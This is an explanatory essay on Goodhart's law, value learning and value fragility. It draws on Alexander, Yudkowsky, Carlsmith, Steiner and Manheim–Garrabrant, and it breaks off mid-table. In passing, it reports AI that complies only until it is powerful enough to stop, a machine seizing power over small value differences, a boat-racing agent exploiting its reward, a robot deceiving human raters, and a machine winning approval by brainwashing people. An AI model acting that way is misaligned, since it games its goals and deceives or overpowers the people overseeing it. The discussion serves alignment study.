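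These remedies do not refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because a person's policy already includes their answer to every question and their reaction to every experiment. An experiment can show which of two specified models describes a user, but someone has to specify the models and decide which behaviour counts as a bias. When a person says they regret something, we still have to assume the regret reflects what they wanted.

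No simple model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong a model can be before the values inferred from it become misleading. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived exact conditions for how far someone's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the model leads to false conclusions about their rewards. But to apply these conditions to a real person, we would need to know how that person's rewards relate to their behaviour, which is what the models were supposed to describe.

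## From measures to happiness and morality (2018–2024)

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In 2018 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, made a similar argument about words. People learn what "happiness" and "good" mean from examples, and several meanings fit the examples equally well. Two people who have learned different meanings will agree about nearly every case they meet, and may discover the difference only when they consider extreme cases. Alexander took the statistics from Lewis's essay on why correlated measures diverge at the extremes, but used them to question whether there is a single thing to measure.

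### Which country is the happiest?

Alexander began with surveys that rank countries by happiness. Nordic countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best), Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people report how meaningful they find their lives. Alexander added that Australia looks very good on a fourth measure, the absence of depression.

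The rankings closely match those in Scientific American's *Finland Is the Happiest Country in the World*, in which the Finnish well-being researcher Frank Martela compares the same four measures. For meaning, Martela cites a study of 132 countries by Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, in which Togo and Senegal are among the top countries. For depression, he cites a World Health Organization comparison in which the United States ranks highest in the world and Finland second among Western countries, although other estimates place Finland near the global average. Martela does not mention Australia, so Alexander's remark about it must have another source.

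More recent surveys still put Nordic countries at the top for life evaluation. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 2023 to 2025 and ranked Finland first with 7.76, followed by Iceland, Denmark and Costa Rica. Alexander had cited Costa Rica as a cheerful country whose people rate their lives less highly. That contrast has faded, because Costa Rica climbed from 23rd place in 2023 to 4th in 2026 (Wellbeing Research Centre, *World Happiness Report 2026*, 2026) and now scores only a third of a point below Finland.

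Paraguay would be a better example today. It ranked first in Gallup's index of positive experiences for 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *These are the world's most positive countries* (2019), and was one of the two leaders for 2023, according to Spectrum News 13's *Global feelings of positivity return to prepandemic levels, Gallup says* (2024). Yet it ranks 57th for life evaluation. Quartz's *The happiest country on earth is Finland* mentions a 2013 survey in which Finland ranked 36th for positive experiences.

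Alexander also suspected that each measure combines different things. The 2024 results in Gallup's *What Is the World's Emotional Temperature?* support this, since a different country came first on each of the five questions about positive experiences. Denmark led for enjoyment (though its lead over Paraguay is within the margin of error), Indonesia for smiling and laughing, Vietnam for feeling rested, Armenia for respectful treatment, and Senegal for learning or doing something interesting. In Senegal, 91% of people had smiled or laughed a lot the day before, the second-highest share in the world. But 61% had been in physical pain for much of the day, the third-highest share, and Senegal ranks 107th for life evaluation. Saying how happy Senegal is requires deciding how much each of these counts.

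Other comparisons, such as Denmark with Sierra Leone, are easy. Sierra Leone ranks 146th of 147 countries for life evaluation, and Gallup found the least enjoyment and the most worry and physical pain there. Any sensible way of combining the measures puts Denmark higher, so the word "happiness" is far from meaningless.

Helliwell and colleagues defend ranking countries by life evaluation, arguing that it is more stable than emotion, varies more between countries and better reflects the circumstances of a whole life. They also note that "happiness" can refer to a feeling or to a judgement about one's life, and that survey respondents seem to understand the difference. These are good reasons for a government to track life evaluation, but they do not show that someone who cares more about daily joy is making a mistake. Martela suggests that happiness as such may not exist, and recommends studying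 the different measures separately.

### Learning a word from examples

Alexander used an imagined child to explain how people could share a word without sharing its exact meaning. The child sees a millionaire with a loving family, and her father says he must be very happy. She then sees a prisoner in chronic pain, and her mother says he must be very sad. The millionaire is more satisfied than the prisoner, feels more positive emotion and probably finds more meaning in life. The child therefore learns that "happy" applies to people like the millionaire, but not which of these advantages the word refers to.

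Alexander compared the child to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new cases. Another child could learn a different rule from the same examples. Asked whether a contented but undemonstrative Finn is happier than a cheerful but less contented Costa Rican, each child will have an opinion, perhaps only because of an accident in how they learned the word "happy".

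He illustrated this with two people, Mr Red and Ms Green, who put different lines through the same scatter of points. On Red's line Finland scores 5 and Costa Rica 4, while on Green's line Costa Rica scores 5 and Finland 4.5. Both place Costa Rica well above North Korea. If their lines differed only slightly, they might agree on 99.9% of questions and never notice that they had different concepts. A compromise line halfway between the two is correct only if satisfaction and positive emotion have a common scale and matter equally.

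Alexander offered no experiments on how children learn. He wondered whether he was repeating the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that conflicting translations of a language could fit everything its speakers say. *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that positive emotion and meaning may not even be positively correlated. It quotes the head of a start-up, who finds the pressure almost unbearable but the work more exciting than anything else, and a Vietnam veteran who loved the war. It also describes imaginary lives with plenty of both meaning and enjoyment, and concludes that a writer can produce any correlation by choosing examples.

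This is a fair criticism of Alexander's diagram. But company founders and soldiers with stories to tell are an unusual sample, so a negative correlation among them may be another case of Berkson's paradox. Alexander's account of learning also doesn't require everything his diagram shows, only that the different kinds of happiness go together in the examples from which people learn the word, as they do for the millionaire and the prisoner.

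### When better measurement does not help

Lewis's model of wealth has a fixed V, so someone who picks the cleverest person hoping to find the richest lacks only information, which they could get from bank statements.

We could know everyone's satisfaction and emotions exactly and still not know whether Finland or Paraguay is happier, because nothing settles which measure of happiness is V. Charlie Steiner later raised this difficulty for Goodhart's law.

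If "happiness" is ambiguous, Red and Green could end their argument by using two words. That would be enough to describe countries, but not to decide what to do. Suppose a minister can pay for either secure jobs, which would make people more satisfied with their lives, or street festivals, which would give them more enjoyable days. Even if she knows the size of both effects, having separate names for them does not help her choose. She could ask what she would want after careful reflection, but the answer may depend on the order in which she reflects, as it did for Nadia.

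### Moral systems beyond familiar cases

Alexander used happiness to introduce his main subject, morality. Utilitarianism judges actions by how much wellbeing they produce, deontology by rules, and religious morality by what God wants. Under all three, stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. Alexander thinks they agree because people developed them to fit the same familiar cases, and a system that didn't fit would never have seemed plausible.

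Moral systems recommend very different things when taken to extremes. Alexander joked that utilitarians should fill the universe with rats on heroin, that believers should live in giant cubes of semiprecious stone and sing hymns forever, and that deontologists should all become libertarians. He compared this to the railway map of the San Francisco Bay Area. Every line follows the same track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger can take any train. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

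Alexander preferred the railway map because he doubted that Lewis's ellipse fits morality at all. On the ellipse, the person with the strongest grip still has strong arms. But a religious believer would consider turning all matter into blissful nervous tissue an abomination, not the second-best outcome.

The conflict can also arise within one person. Alexander described his own morality as an instruction to follow both the Red Line and the Green Line, which is easy until the lines separate and every destination seems wrong by one standard or the other. For example, utilitarianism works well as long as creating and destroying people is hard. If it became easy, some versions would require creating as many people as possible and others would require that there be none, and Alexander found both outcomes repugnant.

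He added that this is a problem only for ethical subjectivists like himself, who think morality depends on what people mean by it. Ethical naturalists, who think facts about the world make some things right, can simply do what is right.

### Red and Green spend a budget

A numerical example helps show how much such a disagreement could matter. Suppose Red and Green care about two goods, pleasure and achievement. Red gives pleasure a weight of 0.8 and achievement a weight of 0.2, and Green does the reverse. A life with 8 units of pleasure and 4 of achievement, written (8, 4), scores 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 for Red and 4.8 for Green. For (4, 8), the scores are reversed. Both score (1, 1) at 1, so they agree that either of the first two lives is much better than the third, and disagree only about which of the two is better.

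If Red has a budget of 100 and each unit of either good costs 1, Red spends it all on pleasure, because a unit of pleasure adds 0.8 to Red's score and a unit of achievement only 0.2. The result, (100, 0), scores 80 for Red and 20 for Green. Green would have bought (0, 100) and scored 80, so Red's choice gives Green a quarter of the best possible score.

This assumes that the hundredth unit of a good is worth as much as the first. If each extra unit is worth less than the last, Red also buys some achievement, and Green loses less. The table compares three ways the value of a good might grow with its quantity, *x*, before Red and Green apply their weights.

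| Value of *x* units | What Red buys (pleasure, achievement) | Green's score as a share of Green's best |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 100, 0 | 25% |
| √*x* | about 94, 6 | about 47% |
| *x*/(*x* + 1), which levels off just below 1 | 67, 33 | about 99% |

The weights are the same in every row, so how much one person loses when the other decides depends on the available options as well as on how far their weights differ. If value grows in proportion to the amount of each good, a law requiring at least 40 units of each would make Red choose (60, 40), raising Green's score from 20 to 44. If a new invention could produce 90 units of each good for the same budget, Red and Green would both choose it.

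Even in the worst row, Green is much better off than before. A score of 20 is only a quarter of what Green could have had, but it is twenty times the score of (1, 1), so an outcome can fall far short of the best without being bad.

The outcome becomes truly bad if Green slightly dislikes pleasure, giving it a weight of −0.2 while achievement keeps its weight of 0.8. Green now scores (8, 4) at 1.6, (4, 8) at 5.6 and (1, 1) at 0.6, so the order of the three lives is unchanged. But (100, 0) scores −20, which is worse than having neither good. This case resembles Alexander's railway map more than Lewis's ellipse. In familiar cases the two goods rise together, so Green's dislike of pleasure never changes a ranking and Red has no reason to suspect it.

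### Value fragility

In 2009 Yudkowsky made the much stronger claim that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goal system shaping it has reliably inherited human morals in detail. Human value has many dimensions, and he thought that losing any one of several of them could make everything else worthless. Beings without boredom might repeat a single perfect experience forever. People who didn't care about contact with reality might spend their lives in machines that only simulate friendship and discovery. A future without consciousness could be full of activity that nobody experiences.

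One missing good can cause such a total loss if value is a product of goods, but not if it is a weighted sum, like Red's or Green's score. If Green multiplied pleasure by achievement, Red's (100, 0) would be worth nothing. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) models the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages about 0.03. The model shows how one flaw could ruin an otherwise good future, but it doesn't establish whether human values work like a product.

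Katja Grace, a researcher on the risks of AI, pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples of small differences each remove a whole ingredient, such as boredom, while slightly misjudging how much boredom matters might do far less harm. Yudkowsky sometimes made a broader claim, writing that if we had an exact specification of worthwhile happiness and changed it at random, the value of what an AI used it to build would fall rapidly.

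In *An even deeper atheism* (January 2024), Carlsmith looked for a general argument that proxies diverge from value at extremes. The best he found starts with a proxy U that correlates with value V among familiar options. A very powerful optimiser searches a far larger set of options, where the correlation may disappear. If it does, a top score on U gives no information about V. We should then expect the chosen option to be about as good as one picked at random, and Yudkowsky thinks a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing.

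The argument for value fragility depends on the correlation between proxy and value disappearing. In Lewis's case the correlation persists, so the option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet. Divergence at the extremes therefore does not establish value fragility. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument is not airtight and that someone would have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

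### Do human values diverge from each other?

Writers on AI often use the "paperclipper", a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, as an example of a machine with the wrong values. Carlsmith asked whether humans might be paperclippers to one another, since the argument that value is fragile is not limited to machines. Some of his friends would happily endorse endless repetition of a perfect experience, or life in an experience machine, so their ideal future would be worthless by Yudkowsky's standard.

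People who agree on a lot could still want opposite things. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often support the same charities, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about which kind of pleasure is best, and each might see the others' ideal universe as a waste.

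Carlsmith followed this reasoning to an absurd conclusion, which he does not endorse. If any small difference in values is fatal, a person can trust only themselves with the future. But a book or a love affair may change their values slightly, so they cannot trust their later self either, and must become dictator immediately. Carlsmith treats the reasoning as a warning about its assumptions, and thinks that a great many people would do far better than a paperclipper.

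In a second essay from 2024, Carlsmith separated two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, which he calls value fragility, is that values that still differ slightly after reflection lead to very different futures when someone optimises hard for them. The second is that people who start out with slightly different values will still differ after reflection. Either claim could be true without the other. Everyone might reach the same values on reflection, even though any remaining difference would have been disastrous, or people might end up with different values that produce futures they all like. We should expect to be disappointed by each other's ideal futures only if both claims are true.

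He also pointed out that a machine might seize power even if value were not fragile. A machine that already got 99% of what it wanted could still take over for the last 1%, if doing so were easy and nothing in its values forbade it. Fragility mainly concerns how bad the result would be for humans. It also applies in reverse, because a machine with slightly different values might find a future run by humans nearly worthless, and so have more reason to risk a bid for power.

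### Replies to value fragility

One reply is that human values have a great deal in common, since people of very different outlooks want health, wealth and freedom for themselves and others. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that these people agree mostly about means. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences will both pay for a hospital, because illness interferes with both. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the two will want to spend additional money differently. A life designed for maximum pleasure might be uniform bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

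People might still come to agree by reflecting. Yudkowsky has argued that values differ from beliefs here, because contact with reality corrects false beliefs but not unusual goals. Carlsmith quotes this argument and notes that it applies to humans as well as machines. He calls the idea that most people would converge a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. People who have each walked ten metres from the same spot are still close together, whatever their directions, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles.

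A person's values can also include concern for other people's values. If Red cares directly and strongly enough about how things go by Green's standards, Red will buy some achievement for Green's sake, and harder optimisation by Red will not leave Green with nothing. One of Carlsmith's readers said that values tied together in this way do not diverge at the extremes. Carlsmith thinks that some human values include this kind of concern, at least towards some beings. In the linear example, adding half of Green's score to Red's own is not enough. A unit of pleasure is then worth 0.9 to Red and a unit of achievement 0.6, so Red still buys only pleasure.

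Satiable values offer more protection, as the last row of the table shows. Many people would be content with a long, comfortable life among friends and would have little use for further resources. If Red wanted as little, there would be plenty left for Green. But if even a small part of a person's values can never be satisfied, that part may end up determining how most of the resources are used. *No Easy Eutopia* also argues that limited values can be demanding. On some of them, good things count for less and less as they accumulate while every bad thing keeps its full weight, so a vast civilisation would have to avoid almost all bad things to come close to the best possible future.

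People whose values do not converge can still bargain. Red and Green could split the budget of 100 equally and produce (50, 50), which scores 50 for each of them, or 62.5% of their best. With values that grow in proportion, tossing a coin for the whole budget would give each the same average score (half of 80 plus half of 20), but splitting it avoids the risk of ending up with only 20. With the square-root values, splitting also gives a higher average score than the coin toss. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider partial agreement combined with trade a more plausible route to a very good future than universal agreement. After working through these and related arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from under 1% of its potential to between 5% and 10%.

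Bargaining can also invite threats. If Green dislikes pleasure, Red could threaten to produce even more of it unless Green gives way, and such threats could destroy more value than trade creates. To bargain, each side also needs something to offer or a way to defend itself. Carlsmith observes that people have never depended on having identical values. They live together partly because laws, rivals and checks and balances prevent anyone from remaking the world alone. A society of many powerful agents would help Green only if some of them cared about something Green values, because a universe divided between makers of paperclips and makers of staples is no better for humans than one full of paperclips.

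Another possibility is that nobody will optimise so hard. A superintelligent machine might not maximise a single function at all, or it might follow rules that limit how it pursues its goals. In Carlsmith's example, an AI with slightly mistaken ideas of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness might behave almost exactly like an AI with the right ideas over an ordinary range of tasks. It is unclear how far beyond that range such a system could safely go, and Carlsmith says that nobody has worked out how much optimisation it takes for similar values to lead to very different results.

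Alexander made an exception for people who believe in moral facts. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, describes and disputes an argument for such facts by the philosopher Michael Smith. Smith argued that moral debate has tended to bring people's views together, so rational and well-informed people will probably resolve their remaining disagreements too. He thought the best explanation is that there are moral facts, independent of anyone's mind, that humans can discover. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest other explanations for past agreement, such as pressure from powerful countries and the economic advantages of liberal societies. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

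Moral facts could exist even if people never agreed about them. If so, one answer to the dispute between Red and Green would be correct, and each person's morality would be a proxy for it, with a definite error. This would turn Alexander's problem back into Lewis's, although people would still need a way to find the right answer and a reason to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that the correct view might be too alien to motivate anyone. It might also differ from anything humans value now, even on reflection. Moral facts would settle what Red and Green ought to value, which may differ from V, since V is supposed to describe what they do value.

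## Goodhart's law without a true value function (2017–2021)

When Red spends the whole budget on pleasure, Green loses most of what Green cares about, even though Red has not mismeasured anything. The usual form of Goodhart's law compares a proxy, U, with a single true value function, V, so it does not cover this case. In 2021 the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner tried to restate the law for people who have no V. He started from an existing list of four ways a proxy can fail.

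### Four ways a proxy can fail

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, published the list in 2017, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalized it. The paper describes a regulator who cannot observe V and so allows only states of the world whose proxy score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold increases the selection pressure. Several of Garrabrant's examples use height as a proxy for basketball skill.

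Regressional failure happens because choosing a high U also tends to mean choosing a high error, X. The tallest of a hundred young men is probably a good basketball player but not the best of them. This is Lewis's argument about the tails, and Manheim and Garrabrant also call it "tails come apart." They consider it unavoidable because no proxy is exact. A coach needs a second proxy with unrelated errors, such as a trial game, to learn how good the tallest man is.

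Extremal failure happens when extreme values of the proxy U occur only in conditions unlike those in which people observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, had a pituitary disorder. He wore leg braces and had little feeling in his feet, so he would have struggled to play basketball at all. Sometimes extremal failure happens because a formula fits ordinary cases but leaves out something that matters in extreme ones. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as when a wind is too strong for the instrument measuring it and the readings come out too low.

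Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example, in which U and V follow a correlated normal distribution but only points inside a large circle are possible. If the correlation is 0.8 and the circle has a radius of 10, the expected V at U = 4 is about 3.2, as it would be without the circle. At U = 9, V cannot exceed about 4.4, and at U = 10, the largest possible value, V must be 0.

Causal failure happens when someone raises U in a way that does not affect V. One of Garrabrant's readers imagined a college team that put its players in high-heeled shoes to make them taller, which only slowed them down and injured their feet. A coach who only chooses among players as they are cannot fail in this way. Even a regulator who understands the situation perfectly can cause this failure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of building so many windmills in a windy place that they slow the wind.

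Adversarial failure happens when somebody with other goals exploits the proxy. For example, players might lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a story, possibly untrue, about a British reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Garrabrant's examples also include an AI that does what people want only until it is powerful enough to stop.

Garrabrant considers regressional failure by far the mildest of the four, although later research found conditions under which it is severe. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that it is not an example of Goodhart's law, because the measure has not become worse. Height was already an imperfect guide to skill before the coach used it, and taller players are still better on average. Whether this is right depends on what "worse" means. If the correlation between U and V is 0.8 in the whole population,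 expected V still rises by 0.8 for each unit of U among the top 1% of cases, but the correlation within that group is only about 0.38.

The essay also argues that the adversarial category is too broad. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already described this category as less clear than the others. In later work he argued that failures involving several agents are the same kinds that occur with a single agent, but caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

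All four definitions refer to V, and researchers still usually state the problem this way. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) reorganises the list by separating the mechanisms of failure from the processes that trigger them, but its model still includes a true goal function. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses when maximising a proxy does harm, and contrasts proxies such as step counts and citation counts with "the value that we care about". *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* (2026) examines whether improving a proxy will keep improving its target, and suggests using models of feedback systems, such as the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed. An engine has a definite speed, so anyone can check how well the governor is working, but Steiner doubted that a person's values are definite in the same way.

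### Five choices behind any set of values

Steiner had planned to write about AI designs that escape Goodhart's law, but decided that the usual framing was leading him to write nonsense. If V exists and a machine maximises some U that differs from it, the law predicts a bad outcome. Since nobody can find V exactly, every attempt to teach a machine human values then looks doomed. Steiner's answer, in a series of essays that ended with *Goodhart: Endgame*, was that humans have no V to find. A person is a physical system, and anyone who attributes values to that system has to make five choices:

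1. What state the environment is in. The same person may want different things in a village and in a city.
2. Which physical system counts as the person. It might be the brain, the whole body, or the body together with a phone that stores the person's plans.
3. How to infer preferences from that system. We can describe a reluctant addict as wanting heroin or as not wanting it, without disputing any of the facts about what the addict does.
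4. How to resolve conflicts, for example when the person says different things on different days.
5. How to extend the inferred preferences to new situations.

Steiner argued that no single way of making these choices is privileged, and that different ways can produce very different values. He cited Armstrong's work on underdefined values and Alexander's essay on happiness and morality in support.

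One reader thought the first choice was harmless. Someone might prefer apples in one environment and Doritos in another, and a machine could check which environment the person was in before serving food. If the machine also controlled the environment, it could provide the one the person preferred. Steiner replied that people don't have coherent preferences even within one environment. Anyone who builds a large utility function out of smaller, local ones must eventually infer some of the local ones directly from behaviour, which brings back the same difficulties. The preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found support him.

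### Absolute and Relative Goodhart

Steiner calls the usual picture of Goodhart's law Absolute Goodhart, because it compares a machine's values with one fixed standard. His alternative, Relative Goodhart, replaces that standard with several reasonable models of what a person wants. The law is then about how these models relate to each other, in that pushing the world towards an extremely high score on one model often makes it score badly on the others.

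The four kinds of failure can still occur without a true value function. An option with an extreme score on one model probably scores that high partly because of the model's quirks, and models that agree in ordinary cases may disagree in extreme ones. An action can also raise the score on one model without affecting what the others measure, and anyone who knows which model a machine relies on can exploit it. Steiner sees a practical advantage in being able to compare models with each other, since nobody can compare a model with an unknown V.

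The two pictures lead to the same conclusion in easy cases. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for the score. The program learned to circle endlessly, collecting the same three bonuses while its boat crashed and caught fire, and it never finished the race. This was a failure on any reasonable model of what the programmers wanted, whether or not one of those models is V.

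In harder cases, Relative Goodhart still identifies several kinds of bad behaviour. A machine may model people in a way they would reject, such as by treating an addict's craving as a goal when the addict has asked for help resisting it. It may also settle conflicts between models of people badly. Steiner imagines a machine that settles every close moral question by choosing whichever answer leads to more paperclips. It would be hard to point to a single wrong decision, but people would object to the rule. A machine can also push the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences.

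These judgements rest on inferred human preferences, including meta-preferences about how a machine should interpret people. Steiner accepts this circularity and thinks people need no deep justification for wanting a machine to reason about them in one way instead of another. But he acknowledges that the machine's final values depend on where it starts. Somebody therefore has to choose the starting point, as with the procedures of reflection that Carlsmith examined.

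### A violinist and an implant

To see how the advice differs, suppose Ruth plays the violin in an amateur quartet every Thursday. An AI system has three models of why she does it: she enjoys playing, she wants to improve by her own effort, or she likes seeing her friends. A clinic then offers her a brain implant that would give her a virtuoso's technique overnight and make playing blissful, but would also make playing with amateurs unbearable. The table gives each option's score under each model.

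| Option | Enjoyment | Effort | Friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play with the quartet | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Practise alone | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Watch television | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Get the implant | 40 | 0 | 1 |

All three models rank the everyday options in the same order, so Ruth's choices among those options give no reason to prefer one model to another.

Under Absolute Goodhart, one model is closest to V, but the system has not yet identified which. It should look for evidence, perhaps by checking whether Ruth still enjoys Thursdays when the music goes badly. If it must decide before finding that evidence and considers the models equally likely, it should average their scores. The implant averages 13.7 and the quartet 8, so the system should recommend the implant. Steiner gives a similar example with ten models of someone's taste in food. If nine of them rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10 and the last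 rates it at 1,000 out of 10, the average is about 102, so a machine that averages the ratings will serve the meal.

Under Relative Goodhart, all three models may be acceptable descriptions of Ruth, with no further fact about which is correct. Steiner suggests giving more weight to the pessimistic scores. If the system judges each option by its lowest score, the quartet gets 8 and the implant 0, so it should advise Ruth to keep her quartet. It should also ask how she wants it to interpret her. She might answer that she has always cared most about the music and would happily give up her Thursdays, and the system could then give more weight to enjoyment.

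The two approaches can differ less than they do in this example. Someone who believes in V but knows about the optimizer's curse would distrust the score of 40, because it comes from extending a model far beyond the cases it was built to fit. If they lowered that score to less than 23, averaging would also favour the quartet. Judging by the lowest score has a drawback too, since a low score on any one model is enough to rule out a change. Ruth would have to refuse an offer that scored 40 on two models and 7 on the third. Both approaches also require somebody to put the three models on a common scale.

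### What lies at the extremes

Steiner uses "domain of validity" to mean the region where reasonable models of a person's preferences roughly agree. He compares it to the range of speeds, well below that of light, at which Newtonian mechanics works. He thinks people would generally want a machine to keep the world inside this region, and he counts this wish among their meta-preferences.

Steiner argues that "there is no indescribable heavenworld hiding out in the weird states" where our present models disagree. Someone who believes in V might hope for an ideal world outside the region, so strange that the models fail to recognise how good it is. But Steiner thinks the notion of human preferences breaks down there, and he considers that a bad outcome.

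If no model is privileged, Steiner is right that no hidden ideal exists, because a world could be one only by a standard beyond all the models. But models can disagree long before the concept of preference stops applying. Ruth would still want things after her operation, and on one model she would be far better off. Steiner's description better fits a world whose inhabitants have changed so much that nobody can tell what they want, or whether they want anything.

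*Goodhart: Endgame* applies these ideas to three proposals for safer AI. One is to have people check a machine's plans, which lets them express many different values but works only while they understand what the machine is doing. In one experiment, people training a robot to pick up a ball approved when it merely put its hand between the ball and the camera. Another is to limit a machine's side effects. This helps keep the world familiar, but gives little guidance on which familiar outcomes are good and could rule out ambitious projects.

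The remaining proposal is a machine that imitates human reasoning, but faster and better. Steiner thinks this would do fairly well, since the machine would bring something like human judgement to extreme cases. He worries that its behaviour would stop reflecting human values as designers made it more capable. The designers would also have to decide what counts as better reasoning, which again depends on people's meta-preferences. He does not present any of the three as a solution to alignment.

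### Is V missing or only hard to find?

A reader of Steiner's first essay objected that the five choices show only that V is hard to infer. The reader argued that models describing people by their beliefs and desires never fit anyone exactly, but that this is true of most models and not very interesting. To show that humans have no V, Steiner would need to show that no such model comes close to fitting well. Steiner admitted that he had to be clearer about his claim. He said he was mainly attacking the assumption that people have a utility function against which we can check a machine's results.

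The reader was right about the logic, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves the same gap. Steiner's closing essay makes the stronger argument that even complete knowledge of a person's brain might leave room for different conclusions about what the person wants. If so, a believer in V has to say what else could decide between them. Steiner challenges anyone with a favourite method for finding V to explain how it models people and why it is better than reasonable alternatives. This shifts the burden of proof to the believer, but it does not prove that no method could meet the challenge.

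Another reader was more optimistic that a simple description of human values exists. As a student of systems biology, he had thought living things were inherently messy, but he later concluded that biologists just hadn't found the right concepts yet. He pointed out that the economic value of a nail is complicated, but a competitive market reliably produces valuable nails when makers have reputations to protect. Economists can also state the conditions under which such a market fails. Perhaps something equally simple would lead a machine to human values.

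Steiner answered that the nail market works only in a world fairly close to the present one, and that a clever enough factory owner could get around it. Steven Byrnes added that finding human values is partly a question of what a machine *should* do. It cannot just carry out a person's present preferences, because they conflict. If it aims for whatever the person will approve of in hindsight, it can succeed by brainwashing them. The success of biology is therefore only weak evidence here, because a biologist can test a theory of the cell against cells, while two accounts of what Ruth wants may agree on every prediction about her and differ only in what they tell a machine to do.

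### Assuming V for the sake of argument

The reader who thought V was merely hard to infer also defended the usual form of Goodhart's law. He regarded it as an impossibility argument, which is stronger the more its proponent concedes. If a machine that pursues a proxy is dangerous even when V exists, the absence of V can only make matters worse, or at least different. On this view, people can use the law as a warning without believing in V.

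This argument works well against someone who thinks a roughly correct proxy must be safe. It works less well as a reason to despair of teaching machines human values, because assuming that V exists makes some of the task easier but also narrows the target to one function. Any other function then counts as a miss, whereas without a single V, a machine might do well enough with any of a range of acceptable values, which Steiner calls a "fuzzy blob". Proving that a machine can't learn one exact function therefore doesn't show that it can't learn an acceptable one.

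### Does alignment need a V?

In a later discussion, a reader argued that if there were no fact about what a person wants overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI was aligned with that person, and so no alignment problem. He thought such a fact clearly exists, even if it is hard to predict. Steiner did not find this convincing, because many combinations of goals and errors fit the same behaviour. The reader answered that evolution and the structure of the brain provide evidence beyond behaviour. Steiner replied that we can use evolution as evidence only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want, which requires having already interpreted some of them.

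Steiner denies that each person has one utility function from which every departure is bad, but not that people value things in the ordinary sense. When another reader proposed using Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as V, Steiner answered that it is not a utility function and is "mostly poetry".

Without V, the word "aligned" is vague but can still have a meaning. A machine that broke Ruth's fingers would be misaligned on all three models of her, and one that reminded her about Thursday's rehearsal would be doing what she wanted on all three. If a machine persuaded her to get the implant, there might be no fact about whether it was aligned. We would therefore lose a complete ranking of machines from least to most aligned. We would also need some way to decide which models are reasonable, since a model on which Ruth wants broken fingers could be made to fit her past behaviour too.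 Steiner would settle this by asking people how they want machines to interpret them, but their answers would need interpreting as well.

### When every option is unfamiliar

Steiner said that he would not trust his own judgement of a strange situation if it had been selected because he would judge it strangely. He would want a trustworthy AI to look at such situations and stay out of them. A reader of *Goodhart: Endgame* agreed that these selected cases are very problematic, but raised cases where every available option is new. The reader pointed out that a machine cannot always keep to familiar situations, because the future will differ from the past whatever anyone does, especially if people want machines to invent new technologies.

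Steiner's caution helps most when a machine searches many options and finds a strange one with an enormous score, like Ruth's implant. In that case, she can keep what she has. Suppose instead that an illness is destroying her hearing, and her only choices are the implant and an untested drug that would save her hearing but erase her memory of every piece she has learned. Neither is familiar, and the models may well disagree about which is better. The system could still rule out an option that is worse on every model. Otherwise it would have to rely on Ruth's meta-preferences, and she may never have considered how to weigh her music against her memory.

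## When selecting hard on a proxy fails (2023–2026)

Steiner doubted that people have a single V, but most mathematical work on Goodhart's law assumes they do and analyzes how much damage a proxy can do. In Lewis's model, where value and error both follow bell curves, the option with the highest proxy score is rarely the best one but still has the highest expected value. Since 2023, researchers have found conditions under which selecting harder for U stops raising V or lowers it. The result depends mostly on how often the proxy's errors are enormous and whether those errors occur mainly on bad options.

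### Light and heavy tails

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023) write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value, and assume the error X is independent of V. Like Manheim and Garrabrant, they model optimisation as filtering. They draw options at random, keep those whose U reaches a threshold, and look at the average V of those kept.

Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1), so it exceeds 10 with a probability of about 10⁻²³. Suppose also that the error is heavy-tailed. It is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*³, so it exceeds 10 one time in a thousand. If an option scores above 10, a huge error is about 10²⁰ times more likely to be the reason than a huge V, so the score provides almost no information about V.

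The table gives the average V of the options that pass the filter, for this power-law error and for a normal error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Lowest U allowed | Average V, normal error | Average V, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
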